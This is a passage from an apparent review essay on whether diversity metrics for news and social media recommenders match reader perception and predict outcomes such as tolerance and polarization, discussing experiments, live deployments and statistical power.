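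Starke and colleagues compared news similarity functions based on headlines, images and article text. The full text came closest to human judgement, but all the functions matched it much less well than those for films or recipes. Jesse and colleagues suggest that news may need functions that depend less on taste. Similar wording is also a poor guide to whether two articles share a view, since two articles about the fuel tax can use nearly the same words and reach opposite conclusions.

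This weakens the case for using ILD to measure diversity in news. The near-maximum ILD scores in the RADio tests came from a word-based distance of this kind, and readers may not have found those lists so diverse.

### Which listeners agree with the metric

How well a metric matches people's judgments also depends on who is judging. In *Perceptions of Diversity in Electronic Music*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2021) asked 115 people to compare pairs of short lists and choose the more diverse one. Some lists contained four tracks, and the metric used features such as tempo and mood. Others showed photos of four artists, and the metric used their gender, origin, skin tone and year of debut. A third set combined tracks and artists.

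Average agreement between metric and listeners, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59 for tracks and 0.60 for artists, but only 0.24 for the combination. For tracks, it was 0.77 when the researchers had made the difference between the lists obvious and 0.43 when they had made it subtle. It also varied between groups:

| Listeners | Agreement with the metric on tracks | Agreement with each other on tracks |
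|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge of electronic music | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Medium knowledge | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Much knowledge | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Graduates from Europe and North America | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| All other backgrounds | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Aged 18 to 35 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Over 35 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

The groups that agreed less with the metric also agreed less among themselves, and no single score can match people who contradict each other. Their lower agreement with the metric therefore does not establish that it is biased towards young Western graduates. The group with other backgrounds had only 24 members, too few to tell whether they share a different idea of diversity or have no common one. Perceptions can also change with the wording of the question. Downie and colleagues, whom Jesse and colleagues cite, found that people judged songs differently when asked about "musical" rather than "melodic"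 similarity.

The artist metric and listeners disagreed more clearly on one pair of lists in the combined task. The first list had tracks by four white men, and the second had tracks by four white artists who were not men. Neither list mixed genders, and both had an average artist distance of 0.60, but 72% of listeners called the second list more diverse and 18% chose the first. The music may have influenced some of them, although the audio scores did not differ significantly. Many listeners probably compared the artists with the typical electronic musician rather than with each other. Alternative Voices, which measures how much space a list gives to marginalised groups, is closer to this idea of diversity than ILD is.

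### What readers notice in a news article

*Diverse news, diverse perceptions?* (Beckers, 2025) tested whether readers notice diversity in who speaks and diversity in what they say, which metrics often confuse. Beckers showed 987 adults in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, an invented article about either parcel delivery charges or asylum centres. The article quoted an expert, a representative of a civil society organisation, or both. The quotes supported the proposal in the article, opposed it, or did both. A control version had no quotes. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the article contained various points of view, a diversity of actors and different voices.

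Readers gave articles with two speakers an average diversity rating of 4.71, compared with 4.23 for articles with only the expert and 4.42 for those with only the civil society representative. Differences in viewpoint had a smaller effect. Articles with both views averaged 4.60, significantly higher than those that only supported the proposal (4.26) but not significantly higher than those that only opposed it (4.53). When both speakers criticised the proposal, readers found the article as diverse as when the speakers disagreed. Beckers suggests that people see diversity when there are several voices and at least one is critical.

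The comparison between speakers and viewpoints is not quite fair, because only one of the three statements mentions points of view, while the others are about actors and "voices". The effects were also small, and each version of each article had only about 45 readers. Still, the result for the two critics shows a risk of validating a viewpoint metric against readers' impressions. A metric that counts speakers would match these readers' impressions, and neither would reveal that the article contained only one side.

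The viewpoints still influenced readers. On a scale from 1 to 7, support for the proposal averaged 3.72 after the favourable articles, 3.12 after the critical ones and 3.53 after those with both views, almost the same as in the control group (3.54). But left-wing and right-wing readers differed more in their support after the balanced articles than after the one-sided ones, although this result was only just significant. Beckers interprets it as a sign that people pick out the arguments they already agree with.

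Readers can notice viewpoint diversity when the speakers stay the same. In *Does News Diversity Work Among Audiences?* (2026, first published online in 2024), Hendrickx, Beckers and Van Droogenbroeck gave 208 Flemish adults articles about reparations for Belgium's colonial rule in Congo and about taxes on Airbnb rentals. The articles contained no explicit view, one view or two opposing views. Asked directly how diverse the viewpoints were, readers rated the two-sided articles as clearly more diverse, but saw no difference between one-sided articles and those without an explicit view.

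In the study by Hendrickx and colleagues, readers noticed when an article was balanced but not when it was one-sided. The researchers suggest that one-sided articles don't stand out because much of the news is one-sided. Their sample was highly educated, so other readers may notice even less. On the more controversial subject, readers found an article that confirmed their opinion slightly more credible than a balanced one. A newsroom that asks its readers which articles are fair may therefore be partly measuring which articles they agree with.

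Both experiments used single articles. Readers would probably find it harder to judge the balance of views on a recommendation page, because they would have to combine the views from several articles, some of which they never open.

### Does a metric have to match perception?

Jesse and colleagues judge a diversity metric by whether it matches the diversity people perceive, and want researchers to check metrics for novelty and fairness in the same way. Dokoupil and colleagues argue more broadly that a recommender's success depends on "how users subjectively perceive and value the recommendations they receive". Beckers argues that news diversity can play its democratic role only if citizens are exposed to it and also "receive" it.

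The opposing view is that a recommender can serve a value without anyone noticing. In *User Perception of Fairness-Calibrated Recommendations* (Alves, Jannach and colleagues, 2024), adjusting recommendations for fairness led users to choose more of the items the adjustment was meant to promote, but they did not find the system any fairer unless it explained what it was doing. The providers of those items benefited either way. A general reason for this view, given in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, is that a system that affects several groups cannot be judged only by its usefulness to one of them.

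The two sides are partly talking about different constructs. If a film service uses ILD to keep its lists from seeming monotonous, the construct is the users' impression, and a score that doesn't match it is invalid. Readers' reactions also matter for Activation, because its rationale is that emotional articles move people to act. A high score for articles that stir no emotion in readers would be a fault in the metric.

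A metric can correctly measure how varied people find their recommendations without showing how much variety they want. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 users of the film site MovieLens for *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*. Twelve had at some point felt that their recommendations were too narrow, but six of the ten who gave an opinion about this were neutral.

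User perception is the wrong test of a metric when the value depends on information users don't have. Fragmentation compares different readers' lists, and fairness to musicians depends on everyone's recommendations. Users who see only their own recommendations can't observe either, so if they don't notice a change, that isn't evidence against the metric. The same applies to Representation when the reference is the supply, which users don't see. A newsroom that also wants the public to see it as balanced needs to measure that separately.

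Viewpoint balance is a harder case because readers can find the arguments in the articles if they look carefully. The Belgian results show that quick impressions are too unreliable to confirm or refute a metric. But if careful readers read every article on a page and find only one side of the fuel tax debate, a high balance score is wrong, whatever theory the metric is based on. Defenders of normative metrics can reject casual impressions as a test, but if they also reject informed judgement, they have to say what evidence would count against their metric.

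Under the deliberative model, people are supposed to compare their opinions with opposing ones, so they need to notice the opposing ones to some degree. The Representation metric may correctly show that a page contains both sides even if a reader takes in only the side she already favours. She has then been exposed to the other side without comparing it with her own.

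## Experiments on the outcomes the metrics are meant to serve

Advocates of viewpoint diversity usually expect varied news to make citizens more tolerant, better informed or more willing to take part in politics. If they are right, and if a metric measures the kind of variety they have in mind, people who receive higher-scoring lists should change in these ways more than people who receive lower-scoring ones. Experiments that look for such changes test the metric's predictive validity.

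A change appears only if the scores reflect a real difference between the lists, people open the articles that account for that difference, and reading those articles affects them as the theory predicts. Random assignment is essential because people who already tolerate opposing views may also be more inclined to read them.

Small effects also require large samples. Researchers often express an effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. A rule of thumb gives the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level:

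People per group ≈ 16 / d²

An effect of 0.5 requires 64 people per group, an effect of 0.2 requires 400, and an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600. Asking participants the same questions before and after the experiment lowers these numbers, because researchers can then allow for initial differences.

### Activating language and minority voices

Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *It ain't easy*, tested the ideas behind two DART metrics, Activation (the strength of emotion in the articles) and Alternative Voices (the presence of people from marginalised groups). Their 715 participants in the Netherlands saw news that varied in activating language (low or high) and alternative voices (low, medium or high), in six combinations. They then measured support for a policy, tolerance of political outcomes, tolerance of outgroups, and political participation.

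*Experimenting with Choice Architectures to Enhance News Diversification* (Snurb, 2024), a blogger's notes on a conference talk by Mattis, gives more detail. Participants used an experimental news app to explore articles about a proposed Dutch law on transgender people, then voted on the issue.

*It ain't easy* reports effects that were very small at best after adjustment for participants' demographics and attitudes. Extreme diversification may also have made users less satisfied. By the rule of thumb, a sample of this size can reliably detect effects of about 0.21 for language and 0.26 for a comparison between two levels of alternative voices, or somewhat smaller effects with the adjustments. The experiment is therefore good evidence against moderate effects of a single session, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1.

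The researchers varied the articles themselves, so errors in automatic labelling can't explain the result. For the same reason, even a strong effect would not have validated RADio's software, which treats anyone without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice. A feed with more minority voices could make people more tolerant even if the software misidentified who those voices were.

The choice of subject creates another difficulty, because transgender people in a debate about a transgender law belong to a marginalised group and also have a direct stake in the outcome. Giving them more space may change both who makes the arguments and which arguments readers see. An experiment could separate these effects by keeping the arguments fixed and changing only the speakers, for example in articles about a fuel tax.

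According to Snurb's notes, positive and negative effects might have cancelled out. Earlier research makes this plausible. *Drifting Further Apart* (Schmuck, 2020) cites studies in which positive portrayals of minorities softened attitudes and others in which they deepened existing divisions. If half the readers became more tolerant and the other half less tolerant by the same amount, the average would not change. To detect this, researchers have to decide beforehand which groups they expect to react differently, since a search through many groups afterwards will usually find a difference somewhere.

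The notes also mention the short duration and the possibility that the diversified articles seemed lower in quality. In his 2025 dissertation, *Nudging News Engagement*, Mattis suggests that small effects may add up over time. His other experiments showed that changes in ranking and presentation can alter what people read and remember. For example, participants were 1.5 times as likely to click on an article that the design favoured. These results make it more likely that a recommender can get people to read more varied news, but they don't show that reading it makes people more tolerant.

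### Five weeks with a Swiss news app

In *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy*, Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2022) ran a much longer experiment with far fewer people. They built an app that combined articles from Swiss news outlets across the political spectrum and hid each article's source. Participants used it for five weeks. The control group saw the newest articles first, the narrow group saw articles that matched their politics, and the diverse group saw articles from the whole spectrum, with slightly more from the centre.

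The researchers labelled each article by the politics of its readers. A survey placed every participant on two scales, left to right and conservative to liberal, each running from −1 to 1. An article's score was a weighted average of the scores of people who had read it for more than ten seconds. A like tripled a reader's weight and a dislike reduced it to zero. For example, if a reader at −0.6 likes an article, one at 0.2 reads it without rating it, and one at 0.6 dislikes it, the article's score is (3 × −0.6 + 1 × 0.2) / 4, or −0.4.

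The control group was so large because at least five of its members had to read an article before the other groups could receive it. Heitz and colleagues checked 100 articles by hand and found that topics and positions were mostly typical of the assigned camp. They concede that the labels may still reflect the readers more than the content.

The app changed what people read. The average distance between readers' politics and the articles they read was 0.21 in the narrow group, 0.35 in the control group, which was shown the newest articles, and 0.43 in the diverse group. Readers in the diverse group read articles that were, on average, only 0.08 further from their own position than those read by the control group.

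After the five weeks, participants rated their agreement with a single statement about tolerance, "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views", on a scale from 1 to 5. Heitz and colleagues report that tolerance was clearly higher in the diverse group than in the control group, especially among conservatives. Being in the diverse group explained about 10% of the variation in tolerance that the other factors in the model did not explain.

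That result needs careful reading, because the model allows the effect to depend on political position, from 0 (conservative) to 1 (liberal). The published coefficients give these differences from the control group:

Diverse group: 1.443 − 2.567 × position

Narrow group: 0.577 − 0.813 × position

| Political position | Diverse group | Narrow group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (conservative) | +1.44 | +0.58 |
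| 0.5 | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| 1 (liberal) | −1.12 | −0.24 |

The large positive effect applies only to the conservative end of the scale. In the middle, the diverse lists did no better than the narrow ones. At the liberal end, the model's coefficients imply that the diverse lists made people less tolerant, although Heitz and colleagues describe the effect there as a smaller gain.

The estimates are also implausibly large. Answers to the tolerance question had a standard deviation of 0.72, so a modest change in reading would have shifted the answers of the most conservative readers by two standard deviations. The diverse group had only 28 members, spread over the whole political range, so a few answers could account for the steep slope. A comparison of 28 people with a control group of 88 can reliably detect only effects above about 0.6 standard deviations, and when such a small experiment does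 produce a significant result, the estimated effect is usually too large.

The researchers did not measure tolerance at the start, so the groups may already have differed. They assigned a fifth of the 265 recruits to the diverse group but invited only the more active users to the final survey, so roughly half of the diverse group is missing from the results. A similar share of the control group is missing, but its members may have stopped for different reasons. If opposing views put off the least tolerant members of the diverse group, the remaining members would look more tolerant even if nobody had changed.

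Diverse lists had no detectable effect on political participation or on self-rated political knowledge, interest and competence. The experiment is too weak to show that diverse recommendations make people more tolerant, but it justifies a larger one with more conservatives and a tolerance survey at the start.

### More news about small parties

In their next experiment, *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations* (2023), Heitz and colleagues also measured knowledge of election candidates, an outcome much more closely related to what the lists contained. They adapted a recommender to the deliberative model of democracy, in which viewpoints should get equal space. A poster by Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, *When Recommender Systems Select Political News* (2023), summarises the design. During a state election in Lower Saxony, Germany, 65 people received the news as published, while 78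 others received more news about small parties from the recommender.

The second group read more about the Greens, the Liberals and the category "others". The two groups differed in their knowledge of the Liberals and the far right. The researchers conclude that people read and know more when they see news about small parties. Party preferences did not differ between the groups. More people voted for the Social Democrats in one group than in the other, but in a further analysis the researchers traced this to the voters' party preferences rather than to the recommender.

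The result on knowledge is plausible, since people are more likely to remember candidates they have read about. It gives some support for using party mentions to measure which parties a list helps people get to know. However, a reader can learn a candidate's name without learning any of the party's arguments, which the deliberative model requires.

Heitz and colleagues also found that reading intensively about a party can change the direction of people's attitudes to its issues. This is weaker evidence of the recommender's effect, because participants chose how much to read. Someone already starting to favor a party would probably have read more about it.

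### Scoring posts for hostility

Some social media researchers have started from the harm they want to prevent instead of from variety. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, took eight attitudes from a large political science study, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. They rated how strongly a post would promote each attitude in its audience, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly), and added the ratings to give the post a score from 8 to 24.

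They first checked whether people could apply the score consistently. Two members of the team rated 405 political Facebook posts, and their agreement was 0.895 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The team later had GPT-4 rate 200 of the posts to see whether software could replace the human raters. GPT-4's total scores agreed well with the human ones (alpha = 0.78), and the two rankings of the posts correlated at 0.75.

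Agreement varied much more across the separate attitudes. Alpha was 0.81 for hostility to the other party but −0.09 for support for undemocratic practices, slightly worse than chance. The human raters gave 99% of the posts a 1 for undemocratic practices, and GPT-4 disagreed with them on more than a quarter of the posts. This may be partly because GPT-4 was instructed to give a post a 2 if it contained name-calling or exaggeration, even if it did not support any undemocratic practice. A high total can therefore come largely from an angry tone, so the name "anti-democratic attitudes" overstates what the score measures.

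Before bringing in GPT-4, Jia and colleagues used the human scores to test whether changing a feed affected its readers. They assigned 1,380 supporters of the two main US parties to one of seven conditions. Six of the groups read 60 political posts each, which took about seven minutes on average, and the seventh saw no feed. Everyone then rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The table compares hostility, the reverse of warmth, with its level in a feed ranked by likes, comments and shares:

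| Feed | Difference in hostility |
|---|---|
| High-scoring posts moved to the bottom | −5.0 |
| High-scoring posts replaced | −4.5 |
| High-scoring posts hidden behind warnings | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Newest posts first | −4.8 |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 (not significant) |
| No feed | −8.1 |

Moving high-scoring posts down reduced hostility by a quarter of a standard deviation, but showing the newest posts first reduced it just as much without using any score. Seeing no feed had the largest effect. These results suggest that ranking by engagement made people more hostile and that moving high-scoring posts down mostly reversed that increase.

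The paper describes a correction for testing many pairs of feeds, but the p-values it reports for this experiment match uncorrected tests. After a correction for all 21 pairs, only two differences would remain significant, and both involve the group without a feed. The benefit of moving posts down is more credible than this implies, because it appeared again in a second experiment with 558 people. GPT-4's scores worked about as well as the human ones in that experiment. It did not include a chronological feed, so it can't show whether using the score improves on chronological order.

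The balanced feed, which a metric such as Representation would favour, barely differed from the engagement feed. It did 4 points worse than the feed that moved hostile posts down, but the difference was not quite significant. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices.

### Live feeds and larger samples

People seldom read 60 political posts in a row on an unfamiliar website. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues therefore moved the test to participants' own feeds on X. They recruited Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign and gave them a browser extension that could reorder the feed while they used it. A language model flagged each political post that expressed at least four of the same eight attitudes.

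The extension did not change anyone's feed for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts down for some people, and for others it added flagged posts that matched their politics. Each of these two experiments had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed one or the other.

| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, with control group | 727 | 529 |
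| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Feelings changed in both directions as predicted, which is much stronger evidence of predictive validity than a single difference would be. Three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers the researchers hoped for.

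The size of the effects is harder to interpret. Removing nearly all flagged posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. If each flagged post did equal harm, removing them should have had a much larger effect. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because they all took the reader's side, or the intervals may be too wide to show the difference.

The experiment also does not show which property of the posts matters. Posts that express four of these attitudes are probably angrier than other political posts, and a simple measure of insults might have worked just as well. A third experiment could test this by moving down equally angry posts without anti-democratic content. Participants reported more anger and sadness when they saw more flagged posts, but they did not post, reply or share significantly more. Activation is based on the assumption that emotion moves people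 to act. These results do not support that assumption, although online activity is only one kind of action.

In the largest experiment of this type, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives intended as improvements. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 US election. The main index of polarization combined how users felt about the parties with how comfortable they were having friends who support the other side.

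| Alternative feed | What it did | Significant fall in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and similar content | Yes, 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted party stereotypes | No |
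| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | No |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum | Yes, 0.044 standard deviations |

All five estimates showed a fall, and the average was 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. By the rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.027 would require about 22,000 people per group. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they compared the groups' changes over time and combined the five alternatives, as they had planned.

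The result is still fragile. The researchers planned to examine ten main outcomes, and if there were no real effects, ten independent tests would produce at least one significant result 40% of the time. The main support for the result is that other experiments found similar effects. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of about 2 degrees, and an earlier experiment by Levy, which asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets with opposing political views, found one of about 1 degree.

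Other outcomes changed less or worsened. The feeds did not affect empathy between the parties or support for political violence, though they slightly increased trust in other people. Add News was designed to improve users' knowledge of the news but did not, and it worsened their reported experiences of social media. A newsroom would therefore consider Add News a modest success if it measured hostility, but a failure if it measured what users learned.

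### Exposure to the other side and bridging divides

Some researchers have more basic objections to viewpoint diversity as a goal. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, want recommenders to increase "mutual understanding and trust across divides", which they call bridging. They stress that this does not mean making everyone agree. They distinguish ideological polarization, a difference in policy positions, from affective polarization, dislike of the other side. A good debate about the fuel tax can reduce the two sides' dislike of each other without bringing their policy positions closer.

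Exposure is a poor measure of bridging because it ignores how each side speaks and how the other side responds. Suppose a page could contain these three posts about the tax:

| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on "greedy drivers" | 80% | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| An attack on "green fanatics" | 10% | 80% | 45% | 10% |
| A commuter's account of what the tax would cost her and what it might pay for | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

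A metric that counts stances would rate a page with the two attacks as balanced, because its viewpoints are evenly split. The average approval rate doesn't distinguish the posts either. A simple bridging score, the lower of the two approval rates, ranks the commuter's account first. Ovadya and Thorburn illustrate bridging-based ranking with a similar comparison, in which the best post is one that both parties like.

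Bail and colleagues found in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization, a result researchers call a backfire or boomerang effect. If this happened regularly, recommendations with better Representation scores could make polarization worse.

Later experiments suggest that exposure to opposing views is unlikely to backfire regularly. In *Exposure to extremely partisan news from the other political side* (2022), researchers paid liberals to read conservative outlets such as Breitbart and conservatives to read left-wing outlets such as Mother Jones. If any outlets provoke a backlash, these should, but the researchers found little evidence of one in attitudes, feelings about the other party or support for democratic principles. In Levy's experiment, news from the other side slightly reduced hostility. Results may differ across these experiments because the content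 did. A metric that records only which side content comes from would count both a newspaper article and a stream of partisan posts as "opposing views".

The evidence that exposure backfires is weak, but that doesn't make exposure a valid measure of bridging, because an effect close to zero wouldn't build mutual trust either. The evidence for the bridging alternative is no better so far. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, Diverse Approval, the treatment closest to Ovadya and Thorburn's example, had no significant effect on polarization. Add News, which exposed people to a range of credible sources, had a significant effect. This doesn't prove that exposure works better, because the difference between the two effects may not itself be significant. Diverse Approval also relied on a language model to predict what both parties would approve of, so the experiment tested those predictions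 as well as the theory.

Ranking posts by approval from both sides has its own bias. If a member of a small minority describes discrimination, her post may annoy most readers on both left and right, and the ranking would then move it down, although under the critical model of democracy it should move up. Ovadya and Thorburn intend bridging to leave room for productive conflict, but a score based on approval can leave that room only if people approve of posts that challenge them.

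Even the outcome measure can improve for reasons other than bridging. Participants in the experiment by Stray and colleagues became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Both changes narrow the gap between their feelings about the two parties, but feeling cooler towards one's own party does not mean trusting the other more.

### What a null result can mean

When higher-scoring lists fail to change people, the metric is only one suspect. Four explanations are possible, and they call for different checks:

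| Explanation | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad metric | The lists had different scores but hardly differed in the intended value | Ask careful readers to compare the lists without seeing the scores |
| Weak dose | The difference was real but too small or too brief, or people skipped the articles | Record what people read, then try a stronger or longer version |
| Wrong theory | People read more varied news, but this does not have the predicted effect | Run a large experiment that confirms the difference in reading and leaves only tiny effects possible |
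| A value that does not depend on effects | The lists were better, whatever readers did afterwards | Ask for the reasons, ideally before the results are known |

If a one-off experiment such as that of Mattis and colleagues finds little or no effect, the exposure may have been too weak. This explanation becomes less convincing as experiments get longer. Stray and colleagues point out that people usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so their six-month experiment probably captured most of the effect on individuals. However, the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The experiment also could not show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and politicians and journalists adapted their posts in response.

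A defender of the theory can always respond to a null result by asking for a stronger treatment, so she should state in advance how large an effect would matter and how long it should take to appear. A null result then counts against the theory if the confidence interval excludes effects of that size. For example, if she expected an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, an interval from −0.02 to 0.02 would count against the theory, whereas an interval from −0.3 to 0.3 would provide almost no evidence either way.

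The theory looks most vulnerable in experiments that changed exposure on a large scale. In one of several experiments with Meta during the 2020 US election, Facebook showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. Stray and colleagues cite it among studies that found no effect on polarization or other political attitudes. This is evidence against the idea that less one-sided feeds quickly make people less hostile. The researchers could still have measured one-sidedness accurately, since a measure can be accurate even if changing what it measures has no effect on attitudes.

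Showing that a metric predicts the intended outcome doesn't prove that it measures what it is named for. A metric called "viewpoint balance" might predict lower hostility only because balanced pages contain fewer insults. To rule this out, an experiment would have to vary balance and tone separately, holding one constant while changing the other.

Under the fourth explanation, the argument doesn't depend on effects on readers. A public broadcaster may owe a minority party a hearing because the party's supporters also pay for the service, even if no listener becomes more tolerant. Under the liberal model, readers may choose their news without having to become better citizens. Both positions are respectable, and an experiment on tolerance can't refute them. But a newsroom that takes either position should not promote its recommender as a cure for polarization, and it still has to show that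 the minority party gets the hearing indicated by the metric.

Effects on readers are a poor standard on their own. In the first experiment by Jia and colleagues, participants who saw no political posts were the least hostile to the other party, so by this measure alone a news site would do best to stop covering politics.

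## Observation of recommenders in use

A real news site has to cover politics, and its recommender can only choose from what the newsroom published that morning. Tests on old logs use a fixed set of past articles, and many experiments use items chosen by researchers. On a live site, readers also respond to what they see, and their clicks change what the system recommends next. Once a company bases decisions on a score, people whose work the score affects have a reason to influence it.

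### Clicks, categories and parties at Ekstra Bladet

Ekstra Bladet began experimenting with recommenders in late 2019. WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, lists the newspaper's aims in *How Denmark's Ekstra Bladet used AI to boost subscriptions by 35%* (2025). They included AI systems that match its editorial values and stay under its control. The best-known result comes from Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2023), who found in *Creating the next generation of news experience on ekstrabladet.dk with recommender systems* that personalisation raised the click-through rate (the share of displayed articles that readers open) by 80%. This is a relative increase, so a rate of 5% would become 9%.

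A click on an article about the budget raises the click-through rate as much as a click on one about celebrities. Vrijenhoek recounts that similarly accurate models at the newspaper recommended very different content, which researchers could see only by counting the article categories.

The newspaper's 2024 RecSys Challenge produced an even bigger contrast. Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2024), in *RecSys Challenge 2024*, compared the leading entries on more than accuracy. Two of them had these scores:

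| Metric | One entry | Another entry |
|---|---|---|
| AUC (accuracy) | 0.892 | 0.882 |
| Intra-list distance | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Share of articles from the "news" category | 41.6% | 4.2% |

An editor who saw only the first two rows would expect the two entries to produce fairly similar pages. The difference in ILD shows that one entry's lists were somewhat more varied, but not that the other's contained almost no news, because ILD does not measure which categories a list contains. The entries ranked articles from a log and no reader received the rankings, so the challenge shows what such systems would select but not how people would react. In a later commentary, *Why Design Choices Matter in Recommender Systems*, Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2025) took the result as a reason to study how well recommenders match norms.

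*Algorithmic agenda-setting* (Einarsson, Helles and Lomborg, 2024) compared real readers during the 2022 Danish election: 63,721 who received personalised recommendations and 16,051 who saw only the editors' selection. The personalised group had a higher share of soft news and, by counts of political actors, slightly more coverage of right-wing parties. Topics, actors and issues also varied less in that group, and measuring accuracy or click-through would not have revealed any of these differences.

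Einarsson and colleagues call the effects significant but small. The experiment had enough participants to reliably detect differences of about 0.025 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect is not necessarily important. They argue that a small effect can still matter if it systematically favours certain politicians, and that a newsroom would struggle to notice such an effect without monitoring.

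They also found that some of the difference came from changes in what people went on to read, rather than directly from re-ranking. Suppose a reader opens a recommended story about a television star and then follows the links below it to three more. A metric that scores only the recommendation list counts one soft article, but the reader has seen four. An evaluator has to record the whole visit to measure exposure.

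The editors' selection is a sensible baseline for a newspaper that wants its recommender to reflect the paper's own judgement, but it is less suitable for deciding whether the recommender is politically fair. If right-wing parties hold 45% of the seats in parliament and get 40% of the party mentions on the editors' page and 43% on the personalised pages, the recommender favours the right compared with the editors, but it also brings those parties' share of mentions closer to their share of seats.

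*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes an established news organisation where a controlled form of personalisation increased both clicks and content diversity. Personalisation therefore does not always narrow the news, and the softer news at Ekstra Bladet is evidence about only one design at one tabloid.

### A broadcaster's public value metrics

The German public broadcaster ARD has tested metrics with an explicit normative purpose on its video platform. In *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (2025), Hauck, Huber and colleagues randomly assigned 109,318 logged-in users to five kinds of recommendations for two weeks. Three groups received personalised recommendations, each from a different model: ItemKNN (which links programmes watched by the same people), ALS (a matrix factorisation model) and Mult-DAE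 (a neural model). Of the other two groups, one received random programmes and the other received a selection from a list made by editors.

The researchers computed clicks, the playback rate (how much of a video people watched) and three "public value metrics". Coverage is the share of the catalogue that the system recommended to anyone. They measured diversity by comparing the descriptions of the programmes in a list. Popularity is the share of recommendations that came from the most popular 2% of programmes, and lower is better.

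| Recommendations | Click-through | Playback rate | Coverage | Diversity | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Mult-DAE | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| ALS | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| ItemKNN | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |

The live test changed the choice of model. On recorded data, Mult-DAE had been about 5% better than the others on nDCG, but real users watched significantly more of what ItemKNN recommended. The three personalised models did not differ significantly in clicks. The model that scores best on a metric computed from a log can therefore differ from the one that real users prefer.

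Hauck and colleagues conclude that ItemKNN did best on both engagement and public value. Among the personalised models, it did do best on coverage and popularity, but it had the lowest diversity of all five groups. The paper describes diversity as average similarity but treats higher scores as more diverse. Random lists scored highest, so the figures presumably show dissimilarity.

The two baselines raise a more basic doubt about whether the metrics measure public value. Random selection scored best on all three, and the editors scored worst on two. If the metrics did measure public value, ARD could serve the public best by choosing programmes at random. The editors' coverage is low because their task is to choose a few programmes that matter to many people. Their list also stayed fixed for the two weeks, whereas a real front page would change. Coverage and popularity can show whether a recommender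 neglects most of the catalogue, but they don't measure whether the programmes inform anyone. The ratings that the Dutch broadcaster NPO collects from its audience come closer to measuring that.

Random selection is nevertheless a useful baseline for the popularity scores. The top 2% of programmes made up 79.4% of the recommender's suggestions, but they also made up 44.5% of the random ones, because the programmes that ARD makes available for recommendation are mostly popular. The 79.4% figure alone would therefore exaggerate the recommender's bias towards popular programmes.

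### Two baselines for Twitter

The choice of baseline matters even more on social media, where there is no editor's front page to compare against. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) uses two baselines. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by the probability of engagement, such as a reply or a long look. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed they came from.

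Compared with the newest tweets, the tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (both by 0.24 standard deviations), and their authors sounded angrier (by 0.47). The political tweets it selected also made readers feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Labelling the tweets with GPT-4 gave similar results. This is useful convergent evidence, because readers and language models are likely to make different mistakes.

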